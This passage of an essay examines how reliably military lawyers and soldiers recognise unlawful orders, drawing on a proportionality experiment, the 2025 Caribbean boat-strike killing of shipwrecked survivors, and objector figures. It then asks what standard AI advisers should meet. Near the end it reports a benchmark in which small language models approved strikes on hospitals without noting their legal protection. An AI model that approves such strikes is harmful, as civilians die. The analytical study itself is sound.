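But closeness can also make the lawyer less critical. A lawyer who eats with the planners and has attended memorial services for the unit's dead may start looking for a legal way to carry out each strike the commander wants, and stop asking whether the strike is lawful at all. An independent hierarchy should help, because the lawyer's career then depends less on pleasing the commander. In the two arrangements the ICRC describes, advisers answer either to the commander alone or to both the commander and the defense ministry's legal department. Legal approval of harsh interrogation after 2001 began with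 an adviser to the general who had asked for it, while several lawyers outside the general's command objected.

The geographer Craig Jones is more skeptical in his book *The War Lawyers* (2020), which also draws on interviews with military lawyers. He argues that law and lawyers restrain armed forces but also help them use violence, partly because a strike that has passed legal review is easier to defend. The same lawyer can do both. By suggesting a smaller bomb, the adviser in the warehouse example probably saved civilian lives and also made the attack easier to approve.

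Interviews with legal advisers can show how they work, but don't reliably show how often they are right. A lawyer who has gradually adopted the commander's view is unlikely to have noticed, and so can't report it. Counting how often lawyers reject strikes wouldn't reliably measure their accuracy either. Lawyers who approve nearly every strike may be too compliant, or the planners may have learned which targets to drop before the lawyers see them.

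### An experiment on proportionality

Proportionality is one of the hardest questions for an adviser. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but it doesn't specify how many deaths are too many. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) tested whether experts give similar answers. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reported the same experiment in the European Journal of International Law.

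The 1,483 participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the ethics or law of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The officers had served for 17 years on average, and 62 percent had combat experience. About 46 percent of the academics worked in law, and 70 percent said they were qualified to serve on an official inquiry. None of the groups consisted of practicing legal advisers, though the officers may have included a few that the published description does not mention.

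Participants read about a fictional war in which country B has invaded country A to annex territory. After two weeks of heavy losses on both sides, A has the chance to bomb two targets, each beside a densely populated area. One is B's general staff headquarters, which has considerable strategic value. The other is a fairly small air base, one of three that B uses. A must decide today and has no less harmful way to gain the same advantage.

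Participants who accepted a target as legitimate could say that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, even with almost any number of civilian deaths, or up to a number of civilian deaths they specified. They could also say they had no reasoned answer. The researchers varied the order of the targets and whether the attack was in the past or the future. They told some participants that the attack would kill, or had killed, about 30 civilians, to see whether this number influenced their answers.

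The table shows the answers of those who gave a number. The "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters.

| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half) | Air base: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 deaths (50–500) | 50 deaths (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 deaths (30–200) | 50 deaths (20–100) |
| American public | 47.5 deaths (10–100) | 40 deaths (12–100) |

Academics at the 75th percentile would accept ten times as many deaths at the headquarters as those at the 25th. A few answers were far outside the middle half of responses. The officers' average for the headquarters was 11,448 deaths, and the published statistics suggest that one officer's answer of about a million accounts for most of that figure.

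These figures come from a minority of each group. Only 66 academics and 99 officers gave a number for the headquarters. Some of the others rejected the target, chose one of the extreme answers or said they had no reasoned answer, so the table leaves out some of the disagreement.

The experts did seem to understand the principle. They were less likely than the public to choose the extreme answers, and on average they accepted more deaths at the more valuable target, while the public's answers did not reliably differ between the targets. But the experts still did not give similar numbers to one another.

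### Who disagreed, and why

Nationality affected the answers much more than the academics' fields or the officers' combat experience, which made little difference. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American officers' answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers. The span was 935 for the American academics and 115 for the other academics.

Statman and colleagues point out that the Americans also gave higher numbers, and that people distinguish less finely between large numbers than between small ones. This explains part of the wider spread. If it explained all of it, the spread would be roughly the same multiple of the median in each group, but for the headquarters it was 5.43 times the median among American officers and 1.15 times among the non-American academics.

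The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* calls the Israeli officers' lower tolerance for civilian deaths the most interesting finding. It quotes Statman as saying they are far less tolerant than their "international counterparts", but the only other officers in the experiment were American. The officers were also asked about an invented war between two states, so their answers don't show how either army weighs civilian deaths in its own wars.

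The evidence of bias is weaker than the evidence of disagreement. The researchers conclude that irrelevant details influenced academics and the public but not officers. In their regression, however, none of these influences is significant at the usual 5 percent level for any group, so it is too early to conclude that officers resist them better than academics do.

Participants may also have disagreed partly because they imagined different facts. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who replied to the study, attributes some of the disagreement to differing estimates of the military advantage, and some to the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions. A real adviser could ask the operations staff what destroying the headquarters would achieve. Rules of engagement and earlier decisions by superiors can also make advisers' answers more alike, which would make their advice more predictable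 but not necessarily more correct.

### What the spread means for advice

Advisers only have to say whether a particular strike is lawful, and they can agree on that even if the highest number of deaths they would accept differs widely. If A expects the strike on the headquarters to kill 20 civilians, at least three-quarters of the academics and officers who gave a number would allow it. If A expects 100 deaths, at least half of these academics would allow it and at least half of these officers would not, so the advice could easily depend on which expert was on duty.

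How often this disagreement affects decisions depends on how many real strikes fall in the disputed range. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan write that most do, but they offer no data on actual strikes. If most planned strikes are expected to cause few or no deaths, the disagreement would affect fewer decisions, although those would be among the most lethal.

Amichai Cohen, an international law expert who also replied to the study, questions its assumption that proportionality is meant to produce a number. In his view, the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders take precautions, such as gathering intelligence, planning to reduce harm, giving warnings where possible and investigating afterwards. He notes that no court has convicted anyone solely because the number of deaths was excessive, and that defendants convicted of disproportionate attacks by international courts had also failed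 to take precautions.

Cohen's view suggests that it would be fairer to assess advisers by the precautions they request, because an observer can check whether a lawyer asked for night surveillance or a smaller bomb. The experiment didn't test this, because its scenario stated that no less harmful option existed. But precautions don't remove the need to weigh deaths against military advantage. Even after planners take every precaution they can, a strike may still be likely to kill 100 people, and the commander will want to know whether it is lawful.

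Kremnitzer suggests asking how many of one's own civilians the enemy could acceptably kill for a similar advantage. He also proposes mock trials, with practitioners arguing a range of cases, to make up for the lack of court decisions. Both ideas might bring advisers' answers closer together, which an experiment like this one could test. However, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character more than on rules.

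### Hard weighing and clear prohibitions

Reliability can mean that advisers agree with one another when they weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, or that they correctly recognize orders the law clearly forbids, such as bombing a village in revenge. The experiment measured agreement among academics and officers. Their disagreement about how to weigh civilian deaths is not evidence that lawyers would miss a clear crime.

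The preliminary question about whether each target was legitimate comes closest to measuring the second kind. An enemy's general staff headquarters is about as clear a military objective as there is. Leaving civilian deaths aside, 97 percent of officers, 91 percent of academics and 74 percent of the public called it a legitimate target. If those who said no were making a legal judgment, their answers were false alarms, and the experts gave fewer than the public did. Some may have objected on moral grounds, though. Both targets were lawful, so the question couldn't reveal misses.

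Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan say in their reply that experts can reliably identify plainly excessive harm. This is plausible, but the experiment offers only indirect support, because nobody had to judge a strike with an obviously excessive death toll. The death toll that everyone would call excessive may also be very high, since a quarter of the academics who gave a number for the headquarters would have accepted 500 deaths or more.

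There is little direct evidence on how well practicing advisers recognize clear prohibitions. The interrogation approvals show that trained lawyers can fail badly, but not how often.

Researchers could measure how reliable legal advisers are by giving practicing advisers files on strikes that were clearly lawful, clearly unlawful or contested, without telling them which were which. The clear cases would show how often advisers approve unlawful strikes or reject lawful ones, and the contested cases would show how much they agree with each other. A few files should leave out an important fact, such as who sleeps in the building, to test whether the adviser asks about it.

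### No known error rate

No armed force appears to have published audited figures on how often its legal advice later proved wrong. The advice is usually confidential and the intelligence behind it secret, so outsiders can rarely compare the two. Civilian deaths are a poor substitute for an audit because lawful strikes can kill civilians and an unlawful strike may hit an empty building.

Investigations tend to begin after someone reports civilian deaths, so they are more likely to find unlawful strikes that a lawyer approved than lawful strikes that a lawyer blocked. Blocking a lawful strike can also cause harm, for example if the enemy later fires rockets from a warehouse that the lawyer ruled out as a target, but this harm is hard to trace back to the legal advice.

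An audit would therefore have to sample strike files at random, including rejected strikes and strikes that led to no complaint. The auditors should record separately whether the facts in the file were right and whether the lawyer applied the law to them correctly. Otherwise they would blame the lawyer for the analysts' failure to notice the guard's family, or excuse a lawyer who never asked about them.

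The auditors should also judge the advice before they learn what happened, for example by working from a file that omits the outcome. The law requires them to consider only the information available at the time of the decision, which is difficult after seeing photographs of dead children. Broude and Levy (2019) designed an experiment to test how well laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience can disregard the outcome.

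## The American boat strikes of 2025 and 2026

During an American attack on a boat in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025, the commander asked his lawyer about firing again at the wreck, which had two survivors on it. Outsiders rarely learn what a legal adviser told a commander about a strike, but this exchange is partly known. The attack began a campaign against boats that the Trump administration accuses of smuggling drugs. The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels and may therefore kill their members as it would enemy soldiers. Many legal experts say that no such conflict exists and that the killings are murder.

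### 45 minutes on the wreck

The boat carried 11 people, and the first strike killed nine. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that the two survivors pulled themselves onto the overturned hull and waved their arms while an American aircraft filmed them. Admiral Frank Bradley, who then headed Joint Special Operations Command, was at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. He consulted the command's staff judge advocate, its senior lawyer. About 45 minutes after the first strike, a second missile, fired on Bradley's order, hit the wreck and killed both men. Two more missiles sank what was left of the boat.

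The Washington Post and CNN made the second strike public in late November, in reports that Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* quotes at length. Officials have since confirmed some of it and denied some of it, as CBS News' *4 killed in latest strike on alleged drug boat off Latin America* reports. Several important details still come only from people who would not give their names:

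| Question | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Did Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth order everyone killed? | He denies it, and lawmakers say Bradley denied it too | One of two people with direct knowledge said "the order was to kill everybody" |
| Who ordered the second strike? | Bradley, according to Hegseth and the White House | Bradley, to comply with Hegseth's order |
| Did Bradley take legal advice? | His command says he sought it "and then made a decision" | His adviser judged the strike lawful, and nobody in the room objected |
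| What were the two men doing? | Lawmakers who saw the video disagree about how disturbing it was | Signaling for help or surrender, or trying to salvage drugs |

The adviser's exact words are unknown. A lawmaker told Turse that Bradley had said in a classified briefing that the adviser considered a second strike lawful. The lawmaker was recalling Bradley's account, and Bradley had a strong interest in having had his lawyer's approval. We also don't know what Bradley asked her. The legal question would differ depending on whether she heard that two traffickers were calling for another boat or watched two men wave from a capsized hull.

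The claim that nobody objected comes from the same weak source. If it is true, some people in the room may have thought the order was lawful, while others may have recognized that it wasn't but kept quiet because the admiral had already asked the lawyer.

### The Manual's own example

Lawyers often argue about whether an order was clearly illegal, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual already gave firing on the shipwrecked as an example of an order that troops must refuse.

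Just Security traces the long history of this example. In 1921 a German court convicted members of a U-boat crew who had fired on lifeboats from the *Llandovery Castle*, a Canadian hospital ship. The court accepted that subordinates can normally assume an order is legal, but it called the rule against firing on lifeboats "simple" and "universally known" and held that the men should have refused. After the Second World War, a British military court tried another U-boat crew for killing survivors of the Greek ship *Peleus*. Its legal adviser said that no sailor carries a library of international law, but that the illegality of this order must have been obvious "to the most rudimentary intelligence". The court sentenced the U-boat's commander and two others to death.

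The lawfulness of the second strike is therefore easier to judge than the lawfulness of the first. A drone operator would have to know whether the United States was legally at war with a cartel to judge the first strike, and even specialists find that question hard. The presumption of lawfulness exists for orders like that. He would mainly have to see that two men on a wreck were helpless to judge the second.

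Jack Goldsmith, who withdrew one of the Justice Department's interrogation opinions in 2004, makes a similar distinction in Executive Functions' *A Dishonorable Strike*. He finds the legal argument for the campaign unconvincing but conceivable, and sees "no conceivable legal justification" for killing the survivors as the Post described it. Experts in the Associated Press' *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* say the second strike would be a crime whether or not there is an armed conflict, because it would break the ordinary laws against killing in peacetime and the rule against attacking the shipwrecked in war. Michael Schmitt, a former Air Force lawyer, calls it "clearly unlawful".

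### Was the target the boat or the men?

The White House says the military struck again in self-defense to make sure the boat was destroyed, and that the second strike complied with the law of armed conflict. If the wreck was still a military objective, the two deaths could count as incidental harm, which the law sometimes allows. But the men were on top of the target, and according to the Post's sources, Bradley said on a conference call that the survivors themselves were legitimate targets because they could call other traffickers to collect them and their cargo.

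An official familiar with Bradley's thinking added that Bradley did not see the waving as a "two-arm surrender". Four former judge advocates criticized this argument when Turse put it to them. NextShark's *Military lawyer's role in Caribbean strike comes under scrutiny* quotes one of them, Eugene Fidell, who served in the Coast Guard: "Waving is a way to attract attention. There was no need to kill them." A more basic objection is that shipwrecked people don't have to surrender. The law protects them because they are helpless, and they lose that protection only if they keep fighting. According to Just Security, the possibility of rescue by their own side doesn't change this.

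Bradley therefore needed to show that the men were not shipwrecked. Raw Story's *'Most troubling aspect'*, which relays a Post report, says he based his decision on his uncertainty about this. The Manual requires that a shipwrecked person be "wholly disabled from fighting". Men recovering cargo might not look wholly disabled, but picking up packages of cocaine is not fighting in any ordinary sense. Geoffrey Corn, a retired Army lawyer, points out that even if the men were combatants, the law required a feasible attempt at rescue before another strike. Bradley had 45 minutes in which he could have asked whether a ship could reach them, though it isn't publicly known whether one could.

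Hegseth has defended Bradley. He attributes the confusion after the first strike to the "fog of war", and says that he "didn't stick around" for the second but that Bradley "made the right call", according to Castanet's *Lawmakers hear from Navy admiral who ordered attack*. Lawmakers who have seen the video disagree about it. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, described two people "in clear distress without any means of locomotion", while Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, saw nothing disturbing. Because both men watched the same recording, their disagreement must come from something other than its contents, perhaps their views of what the law allows or their party loyalties.

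The second strike is a single, unusual case, but if the critics are right about the facts, it is troubling evidence that rank, training and legal advice may not stop a clearly unlawful order. Bradley had more than three decades of service, time to think and a lawyer to ask. If the men were still dangerous, the strike is much weaker evidence about how well officers recognize unlawful orders.

### The lawyers and the secret opinion

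The senior lawyer at Southern Command, which runs operations in the region, reportedly had doubts about the whole campaign. The Pentagon has denied that its lawyers raised such concerns. Just Security's *Professional Responsibility and the Boat Strikes* cites a Post story in which an unnamed official also said that no Pentagon lawyer and no one on an eight-member interagency panel had dissented. Yet the same story reports that government lawyers who questioned the strikes' legality later lost their positions. Both claims could be true if those lawyers left before anyone formally asked for their views, but in that case the lack of dissent would be weak evidence that government lawyers thought the strikes were legal.

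Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, months before the first strike. The dismissals may have made other military lawyers more cautious about saying no, though they can't have been a punishment for advice about the boats.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote the main legal opinion, which remains secret. *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes* (Bertrand, 2026) describes a classified opinion from the fall of 2025 that treats at least two dozen cartels and suspected traffickers on a secret list as enemy combatants. According to press accounts, the Justice Department's opinion also promises that troops who take part in the strikes will not be prosecuted, much as the 2002 memoranda reassured interrogators.

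As with the interrogation approvals, a drone operator who has heard of the opinion may assume that his doubts are mistaken. He might also wonder why anyone needs protection for a lawful act. But a general opinion about smuggling boats may not mention survivors in the water. Because the text is secret, nobody outside the government can check whether it covered the second strike. The opinion may not have been final on 2 September.

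Just Security also raises the possibility that superiors told military lawyers to answer only narrow questions and to treat the rest as settled. An adviser at Fort Bragg who had to assume that there was an armed conflict and that everyone on the boat was a combatant would only have had to judge whether these two men were out of the fight.

The professional rules give such a lawyer limited help. The Army's rules forbid him to assist in conduct he "knows" is criminal, but he can hardly claim to know this when the Justice Department has concluded the opposite in an opinion he is not allowed to read. He may ask to withdraw if he "reasonably believes" the conduct is criminal, but a competent authority can order him to continue. Just Security argues that he should at least ask to see the opinion and put his own view in writing, because people will later take his silence as agreement. This is sound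 advice, but it is harder to follow when colleagues who spoke up have lost their jobs.

### A reminder that named no orders

In November 2025, shortly before the second strike became public, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video about refusing illegal orders. They didn't say which orders they meant. Hegseth's attempt to punish Senator Kelly, one of the six, probably brought the message to many more troops than the video alone would have reached.

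The video did very little to help troops recognize an unlawful order. It reminded them of a rule that most of them had learned in basic training, and left them to decide whether the rule applied to a strike on a speedboat. The message from Congress that worked in Oberfield's experiment was bipartisan, whereas troops could easily have dismissed this one as politics. Naming the boat strikes would have made the message more useful to someone who had doubts about them, but also riskier, because a soldier who relied on it might have been court-martialed before a judge who disagreed with the senators.

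### Hotline calls and conscientious objectors

The accounts of 2 September name nobody who refused to take part. The figures journalists have since reported as signs of resistance are for conscientious objectors, and most of the increase in those figures came after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

The counts come from groups that help objectors. The Center on Conscience and War, which helps run the GI Rights Hotline, took on more than 80 new clients in March, according to NPR's *There's growing disquiet in the military. The Iran war made it worse* (2026). Its director told Mann-Shafir that the total since March had passed 100 by May (*As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis*). The Daily Beast's *Shock Military Exodus Under Pentagon Pete Exposed* gives later figures from a report by MS NOW.

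| Group | After the Iran war began | Before |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Conscience and War, new clients | More than 80 in March; over 100 by May | About 50 a year |
| Center on Conscience and War, current applicants | 140 in the summer | Not reported |
| Quaker House, inquiries about objector status | 429 in March, 440 in April | Not reported, but total calls doubled |
| Quaker House, current applicants | About 30 | 5–10 |

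The rise is real, but its size depends on when it is measured. In APR's *What does it mean when U.S. military members become conscientious objectors* (2026), the Center's director spoke in April of a "1,000% increase", which would be 11 times the usual number. By summer the Center put applications at six times the normal rate. Its totals suggest that most of the new clients came in March, and that the numbers then fell but stayed well above normal. In November, Raw Story's *Calls to military hotline hit record* (2026) relayed a Mother Jones report that hotline calls had more than doubled after the strikes on Iran, which may be the same spring rise.

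NPR calls the numbers "a drop in the bucket" compared with a force of more than 1.3 million. The 140 applicants are about one in 9,000 service members. Others may be retiring early or declining to reenlist for similar reasons, but NPR found no hard data on how many. Low morale could also explain many of those departures.

Objecting to war is also different from refusing an unlawful order. American rules require an applicant for conscientious objector status to convince investigators that he holds a "firm, fixed, sincere, and deeply held" belief against taking part in war in any form. The process includes interviews with his chain of command, a chaplain and a mental health evaluator, and can take up to a year. An officer who would fight a lawful war but believes the boat strikes are murder does not qualify, because he objects only to an order he considers unlawful.

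An application also does not show that the applicant received an unlawful order. Callers most often named the bombing of a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war, and few of them can have had any part in it. Some may have judged that attack illegal, while others were horrified without thinking about the law. Helpers also hear concerns about the boat strikes, according to MS NOW's *Troops fighting against Iran and alleged drug smugglers*, but no published count separates these from concerns about Iran.

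Policy requires commanders to move an applicant out of combat work while they consider his case. This gives him a lawful way to avoid killing. Like the men who accepted Major Trapp's offer, he leaves the operation to others.

### The strikes and the inquiries since

A strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people and brought the campaign's death toll to at least 246 by the Associated Press' count, according to NDTV Profit's *US Strikes 'Narco-Trafficking' Vessel In Caribbean, Six Killed* (2026). The pace had slowed by then, from 19 strikes between April and June to four between July and September, according to an inspector general's report summarized in Fakti.bg's *US kills six suspected drug traffickers in the Caribbean Sea* (2026).

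The military has treated some later survivors differently. In late December 2025, people on two boats jumped into the sea before missiles hit, and Southern Command called the Coast Guard to search for them, The Independent's *US strikes three more alleged drug boats, leaving three dead* reports. Commanders may have concluded that the September strike was unlawful, or only that another like it would cause a scandal.

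Official reviews have mostly avoided the legal question. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee promised in December 2025 to find "the ground truth" about the second strike, but a year later no public finding had settled whether it was lawful. The Pentagon's inspector general began a review in May 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America* (2026), it will examine whether the military followed the six phases of its targeting process, from the commander's intent to the assessment afterwards, but not whether the strikes were legal. A staff could complete all six phases correctly and still carry out an unlawful order.

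*Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that, according to two officials, an unreleased Pentagon report on civilian casualties counts no civilians among those killed in the boat strikes of 2025. The administration's definitions may explain that count, because no strike can kill a civilian if everyone on a targeted boat is an enemy combatant. Turse also reports that a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed on 2 September may have been victims of human trafficking. If so, the analysts had misjudged who was on the boat, an error that came before any the lawyers made.

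In September 2026 Ben Saul, the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, wrote that the strikes "plausibly constitute crimes against humanity", according to The Rio Times' *US Strike Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (2026). If he is right, the orders would be manifestly unlawful under the Rome Statute, but the United States has not joined it. Even then, that classification wouldn't show that a drone crew could recognize the crime.

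Three lawsuits could reveal more. In December 2025 civil liberties groups sued for the release of the Justice Department's opinion, according to Wilkins in *Ecuadorian Fishers Who Survived 'Manifestly Unlawful' US Boat Strikes Sue Trump Admin*. Relatives of two Trinidadian men killed in October 2025 sued in Massachusetts in January 2026. In November 2026 Ecuadorian fishermen sued in Pittsburgh over a drone attack that burned their boat in March, hours after Ecuadorian authorities had inspected and cleared it. The United States has not accepted responsibility for that attack, and no court has found it responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US for $5 Million Over Alleged Drone Strike* (2026).

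According to The Rio Times' *Ecuador Fishermen Sue US Over Boat Strike* (2026), the government will probably argue that military action is a matter for the president and Congress. If the Pittsburgh court agrees, it will dismiss the case without deciding whether the strike was lawful. The suit over the secret opinion may be more useful for studying how well soldiers and officers recognize unlawful orders, because the text would show what the government had told its lawyers and commanders to assume.

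## Average soldier or legal adviser: which standard for an AI

Suppose Admiral Bradley had also asked an AI system whether he could fire on the wreck. If it had called the strike lawful, and the critics are right about the facts, it would have made the same mistake as a very experienced officer and, apparently, his lawyer. Whether that makes it a bad system depends on the human baseline. One could compare it with the average soldier or with a legal adviser, or ask whether the whole chain of command lets through more unlawful orders with the AI than without it.

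### No worse than the average soldier

A court asks whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that an order was unlawful. It seems odd to expect more from a machine that does a soldier's job. If a robot sentry obeys criminal orders no more often than the private it replaced, the people passing the checkpoint are no worse off. A stricter standard could lead to more deaths, because a force that rejects an imperfect machine will keep using people who may be worse.

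The ordinary person in the legal test isn't the average soldier. Most of the policemen at Józefów shot when they were told to. A machine that did the same would have been no worse than the average man in the battalion, and would have helped to kill about 1,500 people. The average soldier can therefore be a much lower standard than the law's for obvious crimes. The average is also unknown, because nobody appears to have measured how often soldiers recognize unlawful orders.

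An average also doesn't show which orders people get wrong. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI language models as military planners. The smallest models frequently approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects these places. A soldier who missed just as many violations, but only subtle ones, would be much less dangerous.

### Arkin and his critics

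Ronald Arkin has long argued for comparing machines with soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he writes that robots won't be perfectly ethical in battle but can behave better than people do. He gives six reasons:

- A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who a target is.
- It may have better sensors than a human.
- It need not feel fear or anger.
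- It need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people under stress do. Arkin cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It can combine information from many sources faster.
- It could watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes.

The first reason is probably the best, because the robot only has to wait and doesn't need to understand the law better than a soldier does. But waiting works only if the commander is willing to lose the robot, and it fails if the robot is guarding troops who may die while it waits.

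Arkin bases his low opinion of soldiers partly on the 2006 Iraq survey, in which about 10 percent of troops admitted mistreating noncombatants. The survey shows that soldiers could do better, but not that a machine would, because Arkin is comparing what soldiers did with what robots might one day do. He concedes that it is too early to tell, and lists "daunting problems" that include distinguishing fighters from civilians and making clear who is responsible for what a robot does.

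Arkin's list of reasons why troops commit war crimes includes unclear orders and pressure for a high body count. Both come from superiors, so replacing privates with robots would not remove either. Arkin says that revenge is alien to AI, but a commander who wants revenge can still order a machine to carry it out.

Some critics reject the comparison altogether. The Fiscal Times' *Here's Why Robots Could Humanize War* (2014) reports that people who want to ban autonomous robots from the battlefield think taking humans out of war removes moral judgment from it. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a related worry about a "responsibility gap", in which people and machines share a decision in a way that obscures who is responsible, and also mentions concerns about human dignity. A low error rate would not answer the objection that no machine should decide to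 kill a person. The 2010 paper *…And we are here as on a darkling plain* addresses Arkin's kind of claim more directly and considers it alongside research on soldiers' conduct.

The point about moral judgment has some support in the record of massacres. Many of the men who avoided shooting at Józefów said they were too weak, and Dursi may have refused at My Lai out of horror. A machine without fear or anger would also lack pity and disgust, so it could refuse only by recognizing that an order is unlawful or by following some other rule.

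An experiment with judges illustrates the difference. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. The defendant's good or bad qualities swayed the judges somewhat, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Whether a soldier should be more like the judges or the model depends on whom he sympathizes with, because pity for villagers favors the lawful choice, while grief for a dead comrade may favor the unlawful one.

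### As good as a legal adviser

A machine can store every treaty, manual and published judgment. It doesn't get tired, and it could answer a private on patrol who has no lawyer to ask. The private's own performance seems too low a standard for a machine with these advantages.

People will also treat an AI as an expert. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists commanders deferring to faulty AI planning advice among the risks of military AI. A private's mistaken view of the law seldom persuades a general, but an AI's mistaken view might if it is stated fluently and confidently. If commanders rely on an AI as they would on a legal adviser, it needs to be about as reliable as one.

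The main recent proposal for AI that obeys the law also assumes expert ability. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law, even when their superiors tell them to. They define an AI agent as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert. It would look up statutes and judgments and could consult lawyers in hard cases. Earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate the law into code, a problem Arkin also called daunting. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can already reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say that before giving agents government power, governments should verify that they will obey the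 law even when told not to.

O'Keefe and colleagues also see a danger in the lack of fear that Arkin counts as an advantage. A machine without fear won't obey a criminal order because it is frightened of its captain, but it also lacks one of the strongest restraints on officials, the fear of prosecution.

The adviser's standard is much less useful when advisers disagree. Experts gave very different answers in the proportionality experiment, so a machine could agree with one expert and contradict another. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) makes a similar point about AI tests in general, noting that some moral questions may have no single correct answer and that people often disagree with the answers test designers marked as right.

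O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal also can't work when government lawyers disagree about the law until somebody decides which legal opinions the machine has to accept. If its designers had told it in 2003 to treat the Justice Department's opinions as binding, it would have approved interrogation methods that Mora and Rives recognized as unlawful. If the designers had told it to form its own view, it might have overruled the government's lawyers, which few armies would accept.

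### What the whole chain lets through

The number of unlawful orders a force carries out matters more to the people being bombed than whether the AI or the lawyer was the better judge. The AI's own score at recognizing unlawful orders is a poor guide to that number.

Suppose a lawyer reviews 100 proposed strikes, all unlawful, and misses 20. The commander adds an AI system that also misses 20, and cancels any strike that either one flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about four unlawful strikes go ahead. If both rely on the same faulty intelligence file and miss the same strikes, all 20 go ahead. If instead the AI system misses 30 and the lawyer trusts it and stops checking, 30 go ahead, ten more than with the lawyer alone.

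Speed also matters, because a staff with a machine might review ten times as many strikes. If it missed half as large a share of the unlawful ones, and the proportion of unlawful strikes stayed the same, it would approve five times as many unlawful strikes. More civilians would then die even if the lawyer and the machine both met the standard for error rates.

This standard is hard to measure because nobody knows how many unlawful orders existing chains of command let through. It can also excuse too much, since almost any machine will look harmless compared with a command that already approves nearly everything.

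### Ten soldiers and ten copies of one model

Replacing people with copies of one machine also changes how their mistakes combine. If a criminal order goes to ten soldiers, each of whom independently refuses with probability 0.3, the probability that all ten obey is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, so at least one refuses about 97 percent of the time. Ten copies of a model with the same 30 percent refusal rate, if they always make the same decision, either all refuse or all obey, so the probability of at least one refusal is only 30 percent. The model would need a refusal rate of about 97 percent to match the soldiers' chance of at least one refusal.

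This is a version of what researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) attributes the formal argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that institutions lose the benefit of having several decision-makers when they all use the same model. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies the argument to law and warns that relying on one model can make the whole system less robust, even if that model is more accurate than the alternatives.

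O'Keefe and colleagues have a political version of the same worry. A leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse. If he could replace them with machines loyal only to him, he would no longer face those refusals.

But the contrast between 97 and 30 percent assumes that one refusal is enough. That is true if the order has to pass through ten people in turn, each of whom can stop it. It was not true at the ditch at My Lai, where Dursi refused and others kept firing. The comparison changes if several refusals are necessary:

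| Refusals needed to stop the act | Ten independent soldiers | Ten copies that decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 30% |
| 3 | 62% | 30% |
| 6 | 5% | 30% |

If stopping the act takes six refusals, the AI copies would stop it more often than the soldiers would, because the copies either all refuse or all comply. At Kafr Qasim, each officer was responsible for his own village. With ten such villages, soldiers and copies would both spare three on average, but the copies would spare either all ten or none.

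Real soldiers do not decide independently either. Charlie Company heard one briefing, and everyone there could have formed the same false belief about who was in the village. Few of Milgram's participants obeyed to the end after two others had refused, though a single refusal made little difference in Burger's replication. The probability of at least one refusal falls below 97 percent when soldiers copy one another's obedience, but once one soldier refuses, others may copy the refusal.

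When many independent people can each stop an order, they are also more likely to stop a lawful one by mistake. If ten soldiers each wrongly reject a lawful order 5 percent of the time, at least one of them will do so about 40 percent of the time. Ten identical copies of an AI would all decide the same way, so the figure would stay at 5 percent.

Copies of a model may also differ a little, for instance because they receive differently worded orders. An army could try to vary their decisions more by buying models from several companies, but this may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models made more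 similar errors.

Some of this agreement may arise simply because certain questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Soldiers might all misjudge the same difficult order, which is a good reason to measure their shared errors too.

One advantage of identical copies is that an army can test a model on thousands of orders before using it and correct a mistake in every copy at once. But whoever controls the model can remove its refusals just as easily, while a commander has to get each soldier to comply.

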